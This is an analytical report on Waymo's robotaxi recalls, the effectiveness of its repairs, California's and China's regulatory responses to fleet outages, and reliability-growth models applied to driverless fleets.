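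Recalls are also easy to overcount. Waymo amended its June report in July, so NHTSA holds more than one version of that report for the same recall.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026), bringing the total to eight. Each apparently covers the whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The first six rows of this table come from the federal filings, and the last two from these news reports.

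| Filed | Cars | Defect | Incidents that revealed it | Interim measure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Wrong prediction of the path of a vehicle under tow at an angle | Two cars hit the same pickup | None listed | New software, 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
| June 2024 | 672 | Could hit poles within the road | One collision | None listed | New software and map, complete by 6 June 2024 |
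| May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 collisions | None listed | New software, 7 November to 26 December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | Rising rate of such events; 12 citations | None listed | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | One car entered flood water | Limits based on weather and location, from 20 April 2026 | Still in development at the time of filing |
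| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones and drove through at speed | 13 entries | Freeway restrictions in April and May 2026 | New software, 16 to 29 June 2026, and operational changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | 11 events | No freeway driving | Still in development in late November |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not reliably obey people directing traffic by hand | One collision | None reported | New software, complete by 6 November 2026 |

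The last recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car presumably started moving once it could no longer see the officer. Police in Austin had reported trouble with hand signals since 2023, and this recall seems to address one form of that problem.

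### An update that led cars past school buses

The school bus recall differs from the others because Waymo introduced the fault in an update. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause.

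The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature caused this behaviour only once it was combined with the new predictions, so testing either part alone might have missed the fault.

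Cities want robotaxis to stop blocking buses and fire engines. A feature that makes cars clear the way helps, but it can also make a car move when it should wait. Waymo's repair prioritizes staying still for a school bus over clearing the way for other vehicles. In a few cases, the repaired cars may therefore wait where they would once have moved, which is a sensible tradeoff when children may be crossing.

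Waymo decided on 30 October to release the repair ahead of its normal schedule. The filing mentions no interim restriction. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during pupil pick-up and drop-off. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to, and whether it had a repair and would file a recall. Waymo would have lost many rides by keeping its cars off the road at those hours, but it accepted a similar loss for floods, where it acted on the day of a single incident involving an empty car.

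### School bus violations after the repair

The violations continued after Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. The Austin district counted five in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The Robot Report adds that those five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The rollout took 12 days, so some of the cars in November may still have had the old software, but that cannot explain the violation on 1 December.

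On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not determined why the incidents happened or whether the repair was inadequate.

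Violations could have become less frequent after the repair even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, and the period afterwards was probably much longer. If 40 violations occurred in the two months before the repair and 60 in the ten months after it, most would have come after the repair, but the monthly number would have fallen from 20 to six. The real numbers are not public because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

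Even if cars passed buses much less often after the recall, the repair would still be incomplete. Waymo may have removed only one cause. The recall dealt with cars that yielded to a bus and then moved off too soon. The change in priorities would not help if, for instance, the software failed to recognise the bus's flashing lights. But NHTSA describes the defect it is reviewing as passing a bus "after initially slowing or stopping", so the original behaviour may persist in some situations.

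Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although someone has to record and pursue a violation for it to lead to a citation, and schools close for part of that period. If the violations have stopped, the cars still seem to have needed several more months of work after Waymo reported the repair complete.

### Two suspensions of freeway service

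Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a ramp as closed and entered a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how its cars learned of and responded to closures.

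Despite those measures, the same danger arose in a different way on 18 May, when seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered an active construction area. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The Next Web reported that one rider thought they would die and that Waymo offered three free rides. The company restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

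Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. If the cars had failed independently, the entries would probably have been spread more evenly over the five weeks. A closure lasts for hours, so one car after another can reach it with the same software. The company could limit such clusters by alerting the other cars as soon as the first one goes wrong.

The suspension was less disruptive than a blocked street because cars could still take surface roads, although this could make rides longer, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo then updated the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when a car might be in one. It also found ways to identify planned closures earlier and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and by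 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

The problem recurred after the repair. Waymo reported eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The eight presumably include the entry of three cars into a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, described in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The attempt to get around police cars in San Francisco that month also happened on a freeway.

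The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" that had persisted despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo soon stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country too. It had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

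The November recall covers closed lanes in general, so it is somewhat broader than the June recall. But the DMV's complaint was about construction zones, which means at least part of the June defect remained after the repair or later returned.

It is harder to say whether the repair helped at all. Waymo's cars entered construction zones 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, with restrictions in force for part of that time. They entered closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. By then, the fleet was larger and freeway service had spread to Miami and Austin. If the cars were driving many more freeway miles in autumn, the rate per mile may have fallen considerably. Waymo has not published the freeway mileage needed to check this, and the DMV was concerned with the continuing danger to construction crews, whatever the rate.

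### Floods beyond the scope of the recall

The flood recall also leaves a gap, because Waymo's interim limits were meant for flooded roads with higher speeds. A car is less likely to lose control on a slow flooded street, but water can still strand it in a lane. During the storm of 18 November 2026, water disabled a Waymo in San Francisco, nearly seven months after the company introduced the limits. This does not prove that the limits failed, because the car may have been on a slow city street.

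A recall fixes only the defect the company has defined, which can be narrower than the problem residents see. The interim limits also depend on identifying risky places and weather in advance, so they don't help when a road floods unexpectedly.

### Whether more recalls mean worse software

Waymo filed two recalls in 2024, two in 2025 and four in 2026. Its software could be getting worse, or its cars could be driving more and exposing more existing faults. Waymo's public statements fit the second, more favourable explanation. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, presented the school bus recall as part of a "commitment to continuous improvement", according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

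The rising number of recalls is weak evidence that the software is getting worse. Waymo had driven more than 170 million autonomous miles by June 2026, according to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). In February it was driving four million miles a week, or 100 million miles about every 25 weeks. At that pace, even a constant number of recalls per mile would have meant more recalls per year.

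The threshold for a recall also varies. Waymo filed one after a single low-speed collision with a pole and another after 16 collisions with gates and chains. A company that reports every minor defect will have more recalls than one that waits for a pattern. Filing dates can also be misleading. Waymo filed the gates recall in 2025, but all the known collisions had happened by the end of 2024.

Waymo's recalls for towed vehicles, poles, gates, floods and construction zones all cover software going back to 17 March 2022. Only the school bus recall starts with a recent release. This suggests that Waymo regarded the other five defects as old weaknesses rather than products of recent updates. It does not prove that every fault was present from the first day, because March 2022 may be when Waymo introduced that generation of its system. The construction fault could have gone unnoticed for years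 because the public service did not use freeways until November 2025.

The filings up to June 2026 are better explained by the discovery of old faults than by a general decline. It is much less certain that Waymo then removed those faults. Its cars continued to pass school buses after the repair meant to prevent it, and they were entering closed freeway lanes again about three months after the repair for that fault. No repeat of the towed-truck or pole collisions is known, but both situations are so rare that a few years without a collision would be likely even if the repairs hadn't worked.

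To tell whether faults are declining, rather than just when they are discovered, an outside analyst would need the date each fault entered the software and the number of relevant encounters before and after each repair. The right measures are violations per stopped school bus that a car meets and, on freeways, entries into closed lanes per lane closure that a car passes. Miles alone are too crude because a car can drive thousands without meeting either situation.

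If the software were getting worse, recent updates would cause a growing share of the faults, and failures per encounter would rise. If Waymo were finding and removing old faults, each repair would reduce the rate of the failure it targeted, and new kinds of fault would appear less often per million miles on familiar kinds of road. Waymo probably has most of the data needed to tell which is happening, since its engineers noticed the rise in school bus events by tracking their rate.

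## Measures to prevent outages and limit their effects

A recall repairs one defect after it has caused trouble. Operators can also try to prevent failures, limit how many cars a failure stops, and clear those cars from the street sooner. They need all three because a spare server can't help a car with a flat battery, and faster towing doesn't prevent stalls.

California has written several such measures into law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) created duties towards emergency crews that took effect on 1 July 2026, and the DMV's April 2026 regulations add detail. Another law, SB 1246, passed in September 2026 but applies only from July 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

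### Making failures rarer

Simulation lets a company rehearse events that its cars rarely encounter. Engineers can take a recorded drive, turn off the traffic lights in it and see what the software does, then repeat this with different traffic. Simulation requires computing time and staff but puts nobody at risk.

Simulating one car at a time would probably not have revealed the weakness that the San Francisco blackout exposed, because the cars successfully crossed most junctions where the traffic lights were out. To find it, Waymo would also have had to count the simulated requests for help, scale them up to the whole fleet and compare them with the number of assistants on duty. Smith notes that a federal advisory committee recommended scenario planning and "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" in late 2024, a year before the blackout. No operator seems to have published evidence that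 rehearsing for emergencies prevented an outage.

A staged release works only if the first cars to get it drive far enough to reveal a fault. The invented fault from the discussion of recalls causes one failure every 500,000 miles in a fleet that drives four million miles a week. If 5% of the cars get the release first, they need about seven and a half weeks for a 95% chance of at least one failure. Giving it to 20% of the cars cuts the wait to about two weeks but exposes four times as many cars to a bad release. A long wait also delays any safety repairs in the same software. Waymo's faulty school bus release had reached most of the fleet before engineers found the fault.

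Duplicate servers and data links keep cars connected when a server or link fails. An operator might run servers in two buildings and give each car modems for two mobile networks. The duplicate equipment costs money, and engineers have to practise switching over to it. A blackout or a large crowd can also disable both networks at once. A satellite link doesn't depend on local phone masts, but it works poorly in tunnels and between tall buildings.

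### Limiting how many cars stop

An operator can divide its fleet into groups, each with its own servers, and send updates to one group at a time. As in the beta-factor example, ten groups of 100 cars might have ten small outages a year instead of one that stops all 1,000. The operator pays for ten sets of servers, and the groups still share the driving software and the mobile networks.

Cars can also leave an area before they get stuck. Under California's rules, local emergency officials can send a company a geofencing directive, and the company must direct its cars to leave the area within two minutes, according to the California DMV. After the Austin shooting, Waymo took about half an hour to exclude its cars from the area.

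The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its cars, not to their departure from the zone. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department revised its draft after commenters objected that it went further than AB 1777. The final definition requires a manufacturer to "issue direction to its fleet", so a car waiting for a remote assistant may still be in the zone after the company has sent the instruction. When it announced the rules, however, the department said that cars inside the zone must exit and that violations could lead to permit restrictions.

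The company loses rides when it takes cars off the road early, and many cars leaving at once can add to the traffic. The best public evidence that early withdrawal works comes from the storm of 18 November 2026, when Waymo ran a smaller fleet and few cars reportedly stalled.

### How many remote assistants are enough

Reserve assistants can absorb a surge of requests, but they have little to do on an ordinary day. Waymo told the CPUC that it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call. They can coordinate a response, but they don't shorten the queue unless they can also answer the cars' requests.

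Early drafts of the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* required a fixed ratio of remote staff to cars, which senators relaxed from one person for every three cars to one for every five. If the looser ratio covered every car, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would have needed 600 people on duty, compared with about 70 in practice.

The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) cites a study by Bogg and Birrell that seems to support a ratio of about one supervisor to five vehicles. Supervisors made the best decisions with five vehicles and coped with brief surges of up to nine. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem. But the study tested people who monitored vehicles continuously, while Waymo's assistants answer requests, so the result is of little use for estimating how many assistants Waymo needs.

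Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* rightly objected that the ratio ignored how often cars ask for help. In the worked example of the San Francisco backlog, one assistant could keep up with nine cars that each requested help after every four minutes of driving, or with roughly 100 cars that each made one request an hour. A ratio strict enough for a blackout would leave most of the staff idle on other days. A more useful rule would set how quickly a company must answer its cars when, say, half of them request help at once.

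The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wanted the Legislature to wait to see how the DMV's new 30-second response rule worked before setting ratios. But that rule covers calls from emergency workers, not requests from cars, so a company could comply with it while hundreds of its cars waited at junctions for help.

The final law appears to have no ratio. It requires "communications capacity" for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, and its effect will depend on what counts as the maximum. If the maximum is the number of sessions existing staff can handle, the law would not require more assistants or prevent another queue.

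### Clearing stopped cars sooner

Since July 2026, companies have had to ensure that emergency workers can reach their remote staff within 30 seconds, both by telephone and through a voice link at the car. According to the California State Assembly, whoever answers must have "situational awareness" of the car, so a call centre that only takes messages would not comply. The rule should prevent another 53-minute call, but it doesn't limit how long the car can stay in the way.

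Someone may still have to go to the car. Existing California law did not require companies to send help to the scene, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). SB 1246 will require them to send a local technician immediately after a crash or when emergency officials ask for one.

Lawmakers disagreed about how soon the technician must arrive. An early draft set a limit of 10 minutes, and a later one required arrival within 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. The Assembly's transportation committee called a maximum response time unreasonable because traffic is unpredictable, but recognised the concern about cars interfering with an active emergency. Its objection is much weaker against the 90% version, which already allowed for some bad traffic. The final law leaves the DMV to write guidelines on reasonable response times.

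In a large outage, the number of crews matters as well as their speed. Waymo retrieved 62 cars after the blackout. Ten crews taking half an hour per car would have needed more than three hours to do that.

Letting a police officer or firefighter drive the car away is often the quickest way to move it. The officer in Austin did so less than a minute and a half after arriving, but it can take much longer. In August 2025, a driverless car became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get in and move it, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

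This remedy also shifts work from the company to the city. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, said in March 2026 that emergency crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis, Gioino reported.

For cars without a steering wheel, SB 1246 will require that remote staff be able to turn the car off, move it as responders direct, or put it in neutral so that they can push it. This works for a single stalled car with a good connection, but in a fleet-wide outage the connection may be down or the staff overwhelmed, so responders may be unable to move the car. A control on the car itself would avoid this problem. An earlier draft of the bill required one, but the transportation committee warned that federal law might override state rules on vehicle design.

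### A minimum standard for where a car may stop

Fewer cars would need clearing if they stopped in better places. After the San Francisco blackout, Bryant Walker Smith repeated his proposal, which he had been making for four years, to add a minimum requirement to the definition of minimal risk condition in SAE J3016.

Smith bases his argument on the levels of automation. A level 3 system, unlike a level 4 one, can rely on a person to take over when it fails. Smith considers a car level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance. If it just pauses in a traffic lane "in a way that a human driver would not", he thinks it is arguably level 3. That would be a serious problem for a robotaxi company, because its cars have nobody at the wheel.

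A rule that cars must always leave the lane before stopping would be a problem because stopping at once is sometimes the safest choice. A car with failing brakes or no view of the road should not try to cross a lane to reach the kerb. After a collision, a person may be under the car. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while it was trying to pull over, which is what such a rule would have required it to do.

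Comparing the car with a careful human driver partly settles when it should stop where it is. Such a driver stops immediately after hitting someone, but does not wait ten minutes for advice when a traffic light is out. The comparison helps less with faults that people don't have, such as a broken lidar. A workable standard might require an immediate stop after a collision or when the car cannot detect its surroundings or brake properly, and otherwise give it a fixed time to get out of the lane. Companies would then need to fit each car with enough backup equipment to reach the kerb after most faults, although there may be no free space at the kerb in a crowded city centre.

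California has not gone that far. Its new rules require a company to describe how its cars reach a minimal risk condition, and how they come to a controlled stop if they cannot. China's national standard, as one of its drafters described it, comes closer to setting a minimum requirement.

### What California's rules require

| Measure | Source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer emergency workers within 30 seconds | AB 1777 and DMV rules | In force since 1 July 2026 |
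| Direct cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes | AB 1777 and DMV rules | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Police notices for traffic violations | AB 1777 and DMV rules | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Training and licences for remote staff | DMV rules | Adopted in April 2026; the DMV is phasing in some of its new rules |
| Limits on a company's fleet size, roads, hours or weather | DMV rules | In force |
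| Local technicians, outage alerts to cities, fines | SB 1246 | From 1 July 2028 |
| Emergency plans that scale with fleet size | San Francisco's request to the CPUC | Not a requirement |

The California State Assembly's briefing gives 1 January 2026 as the date police could start issuing notices, while Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives 1 July. The later date is more likely, because the DMV did not adopt its rules until the end of April. The notices look like a weak deterrent because they carry no set penalty and police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on the company to pass them on.

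The DMV's power to restrict part of a service is probably more important. In August 2023, it could only suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, so it arranged a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Now it can order such a cut, limit the operating domain or require a person in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem. The freeway ban of November 2026 shows the appeal of partial limits, since Waymo could still operate on other roads. A cap on fleet size also limits how many cars can stop at once, whatever the cause.

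The rules on remote staff concern competence more than staffing levels. Assistants need training and a valid driving licence, but the DMV accepts foreign licences, so assistants can work abroad. SB 1246 will require remote drivers, but apparently not assistants, to be in the United States. Every added qualification makes it harder to bring in extra staff during an emergency.

SB 1246 will also require a company to tell local authorities the location and condition of its cars during a fleet-wide failure that may endanger traffic or delay emergency crews. This information could have helped San Francisco's dispatchers during the blackout. The California Assembly Communications and Conveyance Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) warned that the draft defined such a failure so broadly that a fault in a few cars could trigger an alert, and dispatchers might receive too many. Requiring alerts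 only above a minimum number of affected cars would mostly solve this.

The fines are small for a company of Waymo's size. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says Waymo will face up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, and up to $5,000 for other violations. The fire department's records of the blackout include three Waymos that got in its way. Even if all three had met the conditions, the fines for blocking would have totaled at most $30,000.

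The industry association opposed SB 1246 mainly because the DMV's rules and AB 1777 were just taking effect. It said the bill would conflict with those rules and had no equivalent elsewhere in the country. The transportation committee agreed that parts of the draft duplicated existing rules. The delay until July 2028 partly addresses the complaint about timing, since it allows two years to see how well the earlier rules work.

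### San Francisco's request for larger plans for larger fleets

The CPUC opened a rulemaking on driverless passenger service in August 2025. SFMTA asked the CPUC to work with the DMV to require an emergency operations plan from each company, scaled to the size of its fleet and service area. Companies would consult local agencies on their plans, test the plans in exercises with those agencies and update them as service expands. SFMTA wants this to be mandatory because it has found that companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit decision.

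Waymo saw no need for the rulemaking to deal with the blackout and pointed to its own fixes and incident team. Those fixes deal mainly with dark traffic signals, but San Francisco is also worried about earthquakes, evacuations and failed mobile networks. The city has the better argument, because queues for assistants can appear suddenly as a fleet grows, and a plan that the company must keep revising would give someone a reason to check for that risk beforehand. Smith and another legal scholar, Matt Wansley, have also called for joint planning that covers overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews.

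Emergency planning is not among the main topics of the CPUC's proposed decision of September 2026. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in Congress in July to set national standards for keeping driverless cars out of emergency crews' way, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

### China's response to the Wuhan outage

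China responded to the Wuhan outage by pausing new permits across the industry, which stopped companies from adding cars, starting new tests or entering more cities, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Gioino. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reported that the pause led to industry reviews and a fall in Chinese robotaxi companies' share prices.

A pause like this limits the size of the next outage by keeping fleets from growing, but it does not repair the fault, and it also restricts companies whose cars never failed. Neither account gives an end date for the pause. It may still have been in effect when Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, because the reported limits applied to expansion and Apollo Go was restarting an existing service.

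New standards have followed the Wuhan outage, but it may not have caused them. National standards usually take a long time to write, so work on the one that takes effect in July 2027 probably began before the outage in March 2026. The June draft's clause on unstable communications corresponds most clearly to what happened in Wuhan. Shanghai's 15-minute limit addresses how long stopped cars stay in the road.

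## Models of how reliability improves with experience

Reliability engineers were predicting how failures decline with use long before robotaxis existed. Their models turn the vague claim that a fleet is maturing into a curve that outsiders can check against the fleet's record. The models also show that some encouraging records are weak evidence.

### Why software does not wear out

The failure rate of many physical products follows a bathtub curve. It starts high because parts with manufacturing flaws fail early, stays low for years, then rises as parts wear out. A robotaxi's tyres, brakes and battery roughly follow this pattern.

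Software has no such final rise in its failure rate, because its faults are design mistakes and a copy that has run for ten years is identical to a new one. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American defence testing, explains why software failures still look random. Code responds to the same input in the same way every time, but nobody can predict when that input will occur. For example, a car might mishandle every junction of a certain kind but reach one only once a year.

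If neither the software nor the roads change, the failure rate should stay level. It can rise without any change to the code if, say, a city rebuilds its junctions. A lasting fall normally requires people to find and remove faults. Engineers call this improvement reliability growth.

A fleet's cumulative failure rate, which is all failures so far divided by all miles so far, can keep falling after reliability has stopped improving. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* describes products whose early failures taper off and leave a constant failure rate. The cumulative rate then continues to fall towards that constant. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 500 failures in its first 10 million miles and a steady 10 per million miles after that. Its cumulative rate would be 50 per million miles after the first 10 million miles, 30 after 20 million and 14 after 100 million, even though reliability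 did not improve during the last 90 million.

### The power-law model

In 1964 an engineer named Duane published data from tests of aircraft accessories. When he plotted total failures against total test time, with both axes on a logarithmic scale, the points fell roughly on a straight line. For cars, with miles T in place of test time, the line is

log(failures) = log λ + β × log T

Removing the logarithms gives the expected number of failures by mile T, and differentiating that gives the current failure rate:

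expected failures = λT^β

failure rate = λβT^(β−1)

Here λ sets the scale and β sets the trend. Both symbols had different meanings in the beta-factor model of shared faults. The failure rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. In 1974 the statistician Crow turned Duane's line into a full probability model, which became the standard in American defence programmes, according to the National Research Council.

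Suppose a fleet's total failures grow in proportion to its cumulative miles raised to the power β, and β is 0.7. Each tenfold increase in miles then multiplies total failures by about five and roughly halves the failure rate per mile (10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.50). A fleet that halves its rate between one million and 10 million miles has to reach 100 million to halve it again. Cutting the rate to a tenth takes about 2,150 times the original mileage.

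The model describes a pattern without explaining it. Its predicted failure rate is infinite at mile zero and falls smoothly even while nobody is changing the design, whereas real improvement comes in steps, when engineers install a repair.

### A model in which the faults run out

The Goel–Okumoto model starts from the faults themselves. Suppose the software begins with a faults. Each causes failures at the same rate, b per mile, and engineers remove each one the first time it causes a failure. The chance that a particular fault has shown itself by mile T is 1 − e^(−bT), so

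expected failures = a(1 − e^(−bT))

failure rate = abe^(−bT)

Total failures cannot exceed *a*, and the rate falls exponentially towards zero. Software companies have used models of this kind to decide when a product is ready. In *Software Reliability Growth Models*, Wood (1996) applied several of them to test data at Tandem Computers to predict how many defects remained in a release.

Long forecasts depend heavily on the choice of model. Both models in the table describe an invented fleet that had 100 failures in its first million miles and was failing at a rate of 70 per million miles by the end of that distance. The power law has β = 0.7, and the Goel–Okumoto model has 204 faults, each causing 0.675 failures per million miles.

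| Miles driven | Power law: total failures | Power law: failures per million miles | Goel–Okumoto: total failures | Goel–Okumoto: failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| 10 million | 501 | 35 | 203 | 0.16 |
| 100 million | 2,512 | 18 | 204 | Practically zero |

The two models agree at one million miles, but at 10 million their failure rates differ by a factor of more than 200. An operator that chose the Goel–Okumoto curve because it fitted the early data could badly underestimate later failures.

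### Why rare faults slow progress

The Goel–Okumoto model's weak point is its assumption that all faults cause failures equally often. Adams's 1984 study of IBM software found that these rates varied enormously. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. According to *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a small share of the faults caused most of the failures in service.

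Adams concluded that most of the benefit of repairs comes from removing a fairly small number of frequent faults, which tend to appear early. Customers might do better to leave other faults alone until they cause trouble, since every repair can introduce a new mistake. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, points out that IBM charged customers by machine use, so Adams had usage figures that most studies lack, but the data set is tiny.

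A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years of running hardly matters to the owner of one computer, but it matters more in a fleet. If 4,000 robotaxis each drove 12 hours a day, they would accumulate 2,000 years of running every year, so the fault would occur somewhere in the fleet about every two and a half years.

Reliability improves more slowly when faults differ in how often they occur, as an example with invented numbers shows. A new driving system has 10 common faults that each cause a failure once per million miles on average, 100 uncommon ones that do so once per 10 million miles, and 1,000 rare ones that do so once per 100 million miles. Engineers remove each fault after its first failure. The table gives the expected failures per million miles.

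| Miles driven | From common faults | From uncommon faults | From rare faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 3.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 22.6 |
| 10 million | Almost 0 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 12.7 |
| 100 million | 0 | Almost 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Each group follows its own Goel–Okumoto curve, but the total failure rate falls much more slowly than the rate from the common faults. Between one million and 10 million miles, the total drops by a little under half, about as much as it would under a power law with β = 0.7. It falls more steeply after that only because the example has no faults rarer than those in the third group, and real software probably has some.

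Littlewood and Strigini give real figures from testing a military-style command and control system. After its 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and a growth model estimated 289 units until the next failure. After the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate was 1,054. The total running time had grown nearly 12-fold, while the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. This corresponds to a β of about 0.47, so reliability still improved faster than in the example with β = 0.7.

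### A ceiling on the failure rate

Nobody knows the failure rates of faults that nobody has found. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, got around this with a ceiling that depends only on how many faults the software had at the start and how much use it has had. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, set out the derivation, which begins with a single fault that causes r failures per mile:

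1. The chance that the fault causes no failure in T miles, and so stays in the software, is e^(−rT).
2. If it is still there, it continues to cause r failures per mile. If engineers have removed it, it causes none. Its expected contribution after T miles is therefore r × e^(−rT).
3. This contribution is small if r is large, because the fault is almost certainly gone. It is also small if r is tiny, because the fault hardly ever strikes. The derivative with respect to r is (1 − rT)e^(−rT), which is zero when r = 1/T.
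4. At that worst value, the contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, whatever its rate.

The expected failure rate from N faults after T miles is therefore at most N/(eT). With 1,000 faults and 200 million miles, the maximum is 1,000 / (2.718 × 200 million), or about one failure per 544,000 miles. The mileage is realistic for Waymo, but the number of faults is an assumption. A fleet that drove four million miles a week would expect at most about seven failures a week from those faults.

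The ceiling applies to the expected rate, so an unlucky fleet could exceed it. With as many as 1,000 faults, the actual rate would rarely be more than about 10% higher.

This ceiling is inversely proportional to mileage. That is compatible with the slower decline of the power law because a rate can start far below the ceiling and approach it later. In the example with three groups of faults, the ceiling after one million miles is 408 failures per million miles, while the expected rate is 22.6. After 100 million miles, the ceiling is 4.1 and the expected rate is 3.7. The formula is nearly useless early on but becomes quite accurate once most of the remaining faults each occur about once in the distance the fleet has driven. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield obtain a less pessimistic estimate by assuming that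 fault rates follow a log-normal distribution.

N, the number of faults, is the hardest input to justify. Bishop and Bloomfield call this the method's main limitation, and it is worse for a robotaxi. Self-driving cars rely on machine learning for their core functions, and a learned system's mistakes do not correspond to separate, countable lines of code. Retraining the system to correct one mistake may also change its behaviour elsewhere, whereas the derivation assumes that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged.

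### Failed repairs, new faults and new cities

The ceiling also assumes that engineers notice every failure and repair its cause at once. If a fault disappears only after it has caused d failures, the ceiling rises to Nd/(eT). With three failures per fault, the 1,000-fault fleet could fail once every 181,000 miles instead of every 544,000. Waymo's school bus violations continued after the recall repair, which suggests that d is sometimes well above one. A fault that the company never repairs keeps causing failures at its original rate, however far the fleet drives.

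Updates that add faults weaken the argument more, because the fleet has not yet driven any miles in which the new faults could show up. Suppose an update adds ten faults to the fleet that has driven 200 million miles. After another week and four million miles, the ceiling for the ten new faults is about 0.9 failures per million miles, half the ceiling for all 1,000 old ones.

Regular updates can stop reliability from improving. In this model, each fault causes one failure before engineers remove it, so in the long run failures occur as often as updates add faults. If an operator's updates added five faults per eight million miles, its failure rate would settle at about 0.6 per million miles, and more driving would not lower it. The operator would have to write updates with fewer faults or test them more thoroughly before release.

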